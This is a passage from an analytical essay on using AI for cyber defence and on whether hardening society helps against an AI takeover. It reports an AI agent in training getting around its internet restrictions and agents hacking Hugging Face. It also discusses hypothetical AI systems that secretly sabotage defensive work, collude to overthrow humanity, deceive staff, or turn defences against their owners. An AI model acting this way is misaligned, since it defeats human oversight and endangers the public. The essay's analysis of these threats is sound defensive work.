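CSIS argues that defenders who keep working at human speed will lose, because attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than people can write and install patches. Nouri adds that neither export controls nor AI companies' safeguards will prevent this. On this view, attackers will have AI whatever defenders decide, so a hospital that refuses to use AI will defend itself more slowly and gain nothing in return.

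The argument is convincing where decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them, or where there are too many for the available staff. No bank could have an employee approve every card payment. The argument is weaker for defences that don't depend on speed, because a passkey won't work on a fake site and an unplugged backup tape survives an attack, both without any AI. A delay in one step can also cancel out the time saved in the step before. If a hospital's tool detects an intruder at two in the morning and nobody on duty has the authority to disconnect the server, the hospital can't act on the warning.

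The argument also depends on attackers using AI heavily. In the earlier example of a hospital choosing between three measures, the detection tool lost money if AI changed little. Whether it is riskier to buy the tools or refuse them therefore depends on how much attackers use AI. Buyers can reduce their risk by planning for the ways a tool might fail.

### When the supplier withdraws the tool

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers of intermediaries lost access too. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* warned developers that Vercel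 did not know if or when the model would return.

Claude Fable 5 was the general version, and Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive work. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws.

Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after about 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, but four days later the company was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. A foreign hospital could therefore lose a defensive tool because of a decision its own government had no part in.

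Before the model returned, Anthropic also added a filter to block the Amazon researchers' technique, and acknowledged that the filter would stop harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A defender who had tuned a tool to the old version would have had to test the tool again.

The suspension probably did little harm, because Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. A suspension a year after launch would have been much worse, because customers might have built their defences around the model by then. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

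OpenAI's pause in September 2026 looks similar but probably did not interrupt customers. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. A ban on tool use would disable most defensive products, which have to search logs and run programs. But when OpenAI announced that it had restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, it said it had resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). OpenAI also kept working on customer-facing products after the July attack on Hugging Face, while it held back some of its training (Fortune, 2026). Customers should still plan for an interruption, because OpenAI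 expects to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Commercial disputes give more warning. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, because SpaceX had bought the company. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. According to the Free Press Journal, the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership.

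OpenAI's decision to withdraw from Cursor affects customers who had no part in the dispute. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that they can keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor if they open their own accounts with OpenAI, but Cursor loses its contractual right to future models. A hospital could face the same problem if its security supplier builds on another company's model. The hospital may have no contract with that company and may not even know which one it is.

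Suppliers regularly retire old models even without a dispute. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises customers advance notice and recommends replacements, so these retirements are more a maintenance burden than a danger.

A second supplier, the usual safeguard, may not be available when needed. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was suspended, customers who wanted OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first needed clearance from the US government (Fortune, 2026). Two American suppliers are therefore not fully independent of each other. The most capable security tools also require the supplier's approval, since OpenAI's *Changelog* lists its specialised access levels as open only to approved defenders. A supplier may also lack capacity for new customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for its latest model had strained its capacity (Osmonbekov, 2026,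 *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

### What 18 days without the tool would mean

Suppose a hospital group's systems raise 10,000 alerts a day, ten of which are signs of real intrusions. Five analysts can each read 100 alerts a day, or 500 in all. An AI tool examines all 10,000 and passes on the 500 it rates most suspicious, which include nine of the ten real ones.

If the supplier withdraws the tool, neither people nor software will read 95 percent of the alerts. The damage depends on what the hospital kept from before it adopted the tool. If it still has simple sorting rules, such as reading alerts about administrators' accounts first, the analysts might find four of the ten real alerts. Without any rules, they would read 500 alerts roughly at random and find one real alert every two days. The last row assumes that the hospital dismissed three analysts because the tool worked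 so well.

| Situation | Alerts read a day | Real intrusions spotted a day | Spotted in 18 days, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool working, five analysts | 500 | 9 | 162 |
| Tool gone, sorting rules kept | 500 | 4 | 72 |
| Tool gone, no rules | 500 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Tool gone, no rules, two analysts | 200 | 0.2 | about 4 |

The harm comes from discarding the rules and the staff, not from buying the tool. Even before they had the tool, the analysts could not have read the 95 percent of alerts that go unread. Keeping the rules costs almost nothing and makes the analysts eight times as effective during the gap.

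### When one update fails everywhere

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors the computers of companies, hospitals and governments for intruders. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which makes it hard for malicious software to switch off. But a serious error in a program running in the kernel causes Windows to halt the whole computer.

CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but small content files describing new methods of attack went to everyone at once. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty content file. Its own analysis, published that August, traced the failure through several steps:

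1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The early rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value, and the tests passed.
3. A rule in the July file did require a particular value in field 21. The program tried to read it from memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.
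4. The software that checks content files before release let the file through, because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
5. CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Withdrawing the file didn't help a computer that crashed every time it started. In many cases, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they first had to type a 48-digit key. CrowdStrike said about 97 percent of its Windows software was running again by 25 July.

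Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day of the CrowdStrike outage. Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days and put its loss at $500 million, though CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for the slow recovery. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, with the largest share, about $1.9 billion, in healthcare. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could measure. About a fifth of the disrupted services directly concerned patients. CrowdStrike disputed the study, which could not confirm the cause of each disruption.

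No attacker was involved, so a failure like this could happen just as easily in a future where AI changes little. The July file contained ordinary detection rules, not an AI model, but many AI defensive tools need the same deep access and frequent updates. A faulty model could also be harder to notice. The blue screens were obvious within minutes, but a tool that began to miss one kind of attack might go unnoticed for months.

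If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of its customers' computers and watched for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have waited an hour longer for protection. With the figures used earlier for an exposed server (a 0.01 percent daily chance of a $5 million attack), the expected loss from that hour is about $21 per server. Even if attackers became 100 times as likely to strike, the expected loss would be about $2,100. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to receive content files.

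### Shared blind spots

Two tools are much better than one only if they miss different attacks. Suppose each misses 5 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. If the second tool misses half of whatever the first one missed, 2.5 percent get through, ten times as many.

Different AI models seem to make related mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The tests used general questions rather than security alerts, so the figure for defensive tools may differ. Anthropic reported in its response to the Fable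 5 order that eight models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Models that succeed at the same tasks may also overlook the same flaws, though this result doesn't prove it.

Criminals can also buy the common AI security tools and rehearse an attack against them until it raises no alert. The attack may then work against every customer at once. A hospital would therefore gain more from adding a different kind of defence than from adding a second AI model. One example is a decoy file that no employee has any reason to open, so that opening it raises an alarm however skilled the intruder is.

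Attackers can write e-mails or other text that misleads the defensive tools reading it. CSIS warns that attackers can even turn a defensive system against its owner.

### Lost skills

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from a study of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel), which Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish clinics had begun using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

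The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

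The study does not prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods. The clinics carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have been healthier, or differed in other ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the later period, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That suggests something besides lost skill accounts for part of the fall. The researchers also followed the doctors for only three months, so they could not tell whether the effect would grow, or disappear with practice.

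Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on security analysts, who may face a further problem. New analysts learn the job by sorting routine alerts, so if a tool takes over that work, the hospital may have nobody in ten years who can judge whether the tool is right. The hospital can reduce this risk by having trainees review a sample of the alerts the tool has closed, which also checks the tool's work.

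### When such a tool is low-regret

An AI defender can qualify as low-regret if its buyer meets these conditions:

- Limited permissions. The tool should take only those actions by itself that staff can reverse in minutes, such as disconnecting an office laptop. It should not be able to delete data, alter backups or disconnect a machine that keeps a patient alive. The hospital should also limit the data it sends. Anthropic, for instance, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate misuse, which matters if alerts contain patients' names.
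- A second supplier. The hospital should test the alternative every month on a sample of old alerts. A downloadable model running on its own machines is a good choice, because nobody can withdraw it remotely, even if it is less capable. Contracts should name the company whose model the tool uses and set a notice period that survives a takeover.
- Staged updates. The supplier should try each update on a small share of computers first, and the hospital should put its own least critical machines at the front of the queue.
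- Regular days without it. One day a month, analysts should sort alerts by the old rules. The tool can keep working in the background, interrupt only for its most urgent findings, and show the rest at the end of the shift, so that the analysts see what they missed.
- A safe state when it fails. The buyer should decide in advance what happens then. A hospital would normally keep its records open to staff and log every access for later review. A bank might let small payments through and hold large ones.

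Suppose the alert tool costs $150,000 a year and prevents $120,000 of losses a year if AI changes little, or $600,000 if AI-run attacks become common. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the supplier withdraws it or an update fails. Either event would cost the unprepared hospital $1 million if AI changes little, or $3 million if AI-run attacks are common. Meeting the conditions costs $40,000 a year and cuts that loss by 90 percent.

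| Yearly net benefit | AI changes little | AI-run attacks become common |
|---|---|---|
| Tool without the conditions | −$80,000 | +$300,000 |
| Tool with the conditions | −$75,000 | +$395,000 |

With the conditions, the tool still fails the climate test, because it loses $75,000 a year if such attacks stay rare, but it gains more than five times that if they become common. The hospital should buy it if it thinks the chance of their becoming common is above about 16 percent. The conditions pay for themselves in both futures, so a hospital that already owns such a tool has good reason to adopt them whatever it expects from AI.

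A bank's fraud filter is probably a no-regret measure because card fraud is already common. This assumes that the filter has a safe state to fall back on, that its updates are rolled out in stages, and that the bank counts the customers whose honest payments the filter blocks. A small clinic with 40 alerts a day doesn't need a tool to sort them, because the filters built into its e-mail service are enough.

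The calculation changes if the hospital plans to pay for the tool by dismissing analysts. The hospital would save their salaries every year, but the monthly practice would help little, because the two remaining analysts couldn't do the work of five on the day the tool disappeared. Hiring experienced analysts takes months, and if many hospitals lose the same tool at once, they will all be looking for the same people.

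## Whether hardening society helps against an AI takeover

The tests so far have assumed that people will still be running the hospital in ten years. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, would break that assumption. People mostly fear this from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and from misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended. If such a system would take over no matter what people had done beforehand, no backup or passkey would help against it. A strict reader could then object that no precaution pays off in "every plausible future".

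Measures that repay their cost quickly survive this objection. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 on a measure that saves $30,000 a year in losses from ordinary crime and accidents. If a takeover came after ten years, the hospital would already have gained $200,000. If it came after three, the hospital would have lost $10,000. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from 2026, recommends a policy and does not claim to predict events. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the United States and China act, and would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. Superintelligence need not lead to a takeover, but a measure that takes eight years to repay its cost is a safe purchase only if people remain in control for that long.

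A takeover that nothing could stop has little effect on which measure to choose. Minimax regret compares options within the same future, so if every option ends in the same catastrophe, that loss cancels out and the options differ only in their earlier costs and savings. Such a future can therefore mean that a measure is not literally "no-regret" without changing the ranking much. The choice depends more on whether some takeover attempts would fail if systems and institutions had been hardened, that is, changed in advance to make them more difficult to attack or disable.

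### How a takeover might happen

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory and Sammy Martin describe two general routes to an AI takeover in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025). AI systems might work their way into the economy and government, then launch a coordinated attack. Or an AI might attack quickly, before anyone has deployed it, by exploiting existing weaknesses.

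Fixing today's weaknesses helps mainly against a quick AI takeover. In a gradual takeover, people hand over power willingly, and security measures don't protect a system from an AI that its owners have put in charge.

The best-known account of the gradual route is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese companies race each other, and the leading AI wins the trust of business and political leaders and later kills almost everyone with an engineered disease.

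Vitalik Buterin published an essay responding to the AI 2027 scenario in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion. Their exchange contains many of the best arguments on both sides.

### Routes that no defender foresees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would find routes no defender foresees. Someone can expect a superintelligence to win without knowing how, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict the result but not the program's moves. Defenders can list only the attacks that people have thought of, and a careful list of weapons from 1900 would have left out the atomic bomb.

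In the comments on Buterin's essay, the researcher Abram Demski also argued that showing the attack in AI 2027 might fail proves little, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better plan than any the scenario's human writers could invent.

Yudkowsky also doubts that defences will arrive in time. Commenting before he had read Buterin's essay, he asked where people could find an AI that talks users out of "AI-induced psychosis", the delusions that some people have developed while using chatbots. He argued that if defensive AI naturally kept ahead of harmful AI, someone would have built such an AI before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid had not led to heavy investment in fast defences against the next pandemic.

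The chess comparison has a limit, because a player who starts far enough ahead in pieces can beat a stronger opponent. Researchers at RAND have looked for similar advantages. According to the summary of their reasoning in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defenders do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if their systems rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. For example, an AI cannot close a circuit breaker remotely if the breaker has no remote control. It would have to persuade or deceive someone who can reach the breaker, which is less reliable and more likely to attract attention.

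Barten replied to RAND in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* (2025). He questioned whether anyone could realistically protect all the equipment that an AI might sabotage or turn against people, and noted that cryptography would not stop an AI that invented a new kind of weapon. He still wanted people to try, but his biggest doubt was whether they would, since most are not worried about a takeover.

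### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

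He applies this to disease, hacking and persuasion, the three main tools of a takeover. On disease, he estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne infection by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3 and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so after these measures each case would lead to at most one more, and the outbreak would not grow.

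That result depends on the measures being in place nearly everywhere. If half of all infections happened in homes without clean air, the factor of 4 would fall to 1.6, and the total factor to 7.2. A patient who would normally infect 15 people would then still infect about two, so the outbreak would keep doubling. A disease that normally passes from each patient to three people would die out. Trials of air cleaning have also not yet shown a benefit as large as Buterin assumes.

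Buterin expects software makers eventually to use AI to find every serious security flaw in a program before they release it. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed could not produce secure code for essential systems, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario imagines. He concedes that in the short term an attacker would find many flaws if nobody else had an equally good tool. Flaws found through Anthropic's partner programme have been repaired slowly, which makes that period look dangerous.

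To counter persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that works only for them and warns them of manipulation. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. If the important decisions are all made within a few years, he thinks it may be enough for politicians, officials and programmers to have such help.

Buterin thinks that a biological war run by AI would be extremely dangerous even with these defences, but that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking. His defences also require that no single AI controls all local police and other physical security, can disable every country's defences at once, or controls information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He still supports slowing the development of superintelligence and making AI systems less likely to do harm.

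### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could block any particular attack, that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, and that defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive. But he objected that the defences would come from the same few companies as the threat. If the only superintelligences are misaligned, nobody trustworthy can build protection against them.

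Kokotajlo also thinks the leading company's advantage would be too large. If automated research ran 20 times as fast as research does today, a six-month lead would equal ten years of progress at today's pace, and a three-month lead would equal five. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had an AI it could trust. He doubts the second condition would be met, because making an AI trustworthy would probably take a company more than three months.

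Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who warned about AI-enabled coups, thought a six-month delay might not matter, because an AI that wants to take over must also wait years for factories, robots and other equipment to be rolled out. That seems right for attacks that rely on new hardware, but it is less reassuring about attacks that use what already exists.

They also disagreed about whether an AI could secretly sabotage defensive work. Davidson suggested comparing the AI's list of the 50 most promising defences with a list of 50 from human experts. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would act on such evidence. He argued that the public does not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, yet has not forced the company to adopt the reforms that outside experts would rank highest. Similarly, an AI could fund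 impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and staff would disagree about whether that was malice or a difference of opinion.

Lukas Finnveden, another of the coups researchers, thought the answer depended on how united the staff were, since a whole company demanding good defences would have much more influence over its AI than a few worried employees. Davidson's test is worth running anyway because it takes little effort, but it works only while human experts can still recognise a good idea.

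### One long plan or many plans

Modest defences at every step of a long takeover plan can greatly reduce its chance of working. Suppose a takeover takes five steps, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of completing each one. It then succeeds 59 percent of the time. If defences lower its chance at each step to 70 percent, it succeeds only 17 percent of the time.

But an AI may have more than one plan. If it has three independent plans, each with a 17 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 42 percent. With ten plans, it is 84 percent. Barten and Martin warn that victory in a single field could break the whole defence. They also point out that defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacking AI does not.

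The number of attempts the AI gets is therefore crucial. If people shut it down after its first failure, it has one attempt, and Buterin's argument is strong. If it can fail unnoticed, or if people notice and do nothing, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger. This makes detecting and investigating small incidents at least as useful as strengthening any single defence.

### When hardening could matter

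Hardening most clearly helps against an AI only somewhat stronger than its opponents. Such an AI still needs stolen passwords, unpatched servers and careless staff, so the measures that stop criminals also hinder it. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Wiblin, 2026), so ordinary security already has to deal with AI agents acting outside human control.

A slow takeover attempt gives defenders time to learn, because an AI that spends years gathering money, access and influence risks leaving traces, and each discovery lets people close a gap. But a slow attempt may also consist of useful work that earns the AI more trust, and security logs would then show nothing unusual. Limits on what AI systems may control would help more than logs in that case, but someone would have to keep the limits in place even while they cost money.

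Rival AIs could help prevent a takeover if at least one sided with people. A LessWrong post on multipolar civilisation argues that many powers can coexist without a single ruler if attacking brings no net gain. Hardening contributes to this by reducing what an AI gains from attacking a rival. But Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences, with no trustworthy one among them, would work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that only one would need to inform on the others, and that people could offer it a reward through courts and contracts that they have a record of honouring. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objected that people could not check whether a superintelligence would keep its side of the bargain.

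Demski added that rival companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. The AIs may therefore be misaligned in similar ways and may overlook the same attacks.

An AI that needs physical means is also easier to stop. Software can't run a power station for long without people or robots to repair it. Gruetzemacher proposes that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. The check would be in the hardware, where software cannot override it. He also wants people to keep the ability to shut down power plants physically, with two people needed to authorise a restart.

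In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo explained how an AI might obtain those means. Companies could convert car factories to make robots, as factories switched to military goods in wartime, or a superintelligence could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. He expects strong pressure to do this because the first to build a robot economy would gain huge economic and military advantages. The hardware checks would therefore have to be in the robots from the start, but manufacturers racing each other might leave them out.

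Suppose that a misaligned AI attempting a takeover could be weak (only somewhat stronger than its opponents), middling or overwhelming.

| Strength of the AI | Odds | Success without hardening | Success with hardening | Cut | Share of the average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 9 points |
| Middling | 40% | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Overwhelming | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
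| Average | | 77% | 64% | | 13 points |

Hardening cuts the AI's chance of success by 13 percentage points on average, and the entire gain comes from the weak and middling AIs. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might instead put the odds of facing a weak, middling or strong AI at 5, 15 and 80 percent, which would reduce the average cut to 3 points. So people who agree about how well each defence works can still disagree about whether hardening is worthwhile.

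If governments delay superintelligence, defenders have more years to protect power grids and hospitals before they face a stronger AI. The delay in *AI 2040* would provide that time, but the plan's full transparency about AI research may work against hardening. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy pointed out that this transparency is partly the opposite of security hardening, because the more people can see the research, the less a company can protect.

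### Surviving a deliberate shutdown

Gruetzemacher also recommends resilience to society's own emergency measures. If an AI were acting outside human control, a government might have to shut down data centres, communication networks or even electricity. Leaders might hesitate if they expected the shutdown to cause mass deaths. The decision would be easier in a country that could feed itself and care for the sick without networks.

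Suppose a government thinks that a takeover would cost $40 trillion, and that a two-week network shutdown would prevent it but cost $2 trillion. The shutdown is worth its cost if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 2 ÷ 40, or 5 percent. If preparation cuts the shutdown's cost to $500 billion, the threshold falls to 1.25 percent. The government could then act on weaker evidence, which probably means acting earlier, while the AI is easier to stop.

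Gruetzemacher puts food and electricity first, followed by medicines. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He thinks no state has acted on their findings, however. Cold countries may be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for such planning in the United States, but the public cannot tell whether its plans would work if essential services were lost nationwide.

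Ordinary outages already justify the cheaper parts of this preparation, such as stored food, offline payments and manual fallbacks. Reserves that could feed a whole country for months are harder to justify without the threat of a catastrophe.

Preparation may also become harder as AI takes over more work. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s even in the slower AI 2040 scenario. Few people would then know how to run a warehouse or a hospital without AI, and practising would cost much more than it does now.

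A lower threshold also leads to more false alarms. If the prepared government received 20 warnings over the years, each with a 2 percent chance of being real, it would order 20 shutdowns at a total cost of $10 trillion. There is a two in three chance that all 20 warnings would be false. Acting each time is still the better choice by this calculation, but few governments would remain in office after ordering several pointless shutdowns. A hostile state could also fake the signs of an escaped AI to provoke a shutdown.

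Gruetzemacher argues that both kinds of resilience might deter an AI considering a takeover, since its plans would be less certain to work. Deterrence would work only on a system that weighed its chances, and such a system might simply wait until it could survive a shutdown. If a society can survive without networks, its government has the option of shutting them down, but it still has to notice the danger in time.

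### How hardening could backfire

Hardening can give false reassurance, which might lead people to develop AI more recklessly and so make a takeover attempt more likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned AI will attempt a takeover. With the averages in the table, the risk of a successful takeover is 7.7 percent without hardening and 6.4 percent with it. If false reassurance raised the chance of an attempt above about 12 percent, a successful takeover would be more likely than without hardening. With the more pessimistic odds, a rise from 10 to 10.4 percent would be enough.

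This is no reason for hospitals to give up their backups. Being able to restore hospital records is unlikely to lead anyone to release a dangerous AI. The danger comes from presenting such measures as an answer to superintelligence, and advocates can avoid it by saying which threats each measure addresses.

Hardening could also take money and attention from preventing misaligned AI. In the same example, spending the money on prevention would reduce the risk of a takeover more than hardening would if it cut the chance of an attempt from 10 percent to below about 8.3 percent. Doing both would reduce the risk further, to 5.1 percent if prevention cut the chance of an attempt to 8 percent and hardening worked as before.

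The conflict is smaller than it seems for measures that a hospital or a water company would buy anyway, because their budgets would not have funded AI research. It is more serious for governments and for charities that work on AI risk. On the Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo listed, in order of priority, the problems that AI 2040 tries to solve: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, jobs, and terrorists using biological weapons. Disease monitoring and clean air mainly address the last of these. A charity that shares his ranking would need a good reason to fund these measures before work on loss of control.

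The most serious drawback is that people may put more AI into critical systems to defend them. Letting AI security tools control power grids, police systems or military equipment would give a misaligned AI the control it would otherwise have to fight for. Buterin warned that a powerful AI could easily turn centrally run defences against the people they protect, and that governments might become dependent on a single contractor. A misaligned defender would be more dangerous than an ordinary faulty update because it might behave perfectly until no one could stop it.

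Anyone buying such a tool for an essential service should therefore ask what it could do if it were hostile. It might be acceptable for an AI to recommend cutting power to a district and for an engineer to do it. An AI that could cut the power itself and lock the engineer out would make a takeover easier, even if it had stopped every ordinary attack until then. If a grid operator can't defend its network without giving an AI that much control, keeping a slower network that its own staff can run would be safer.
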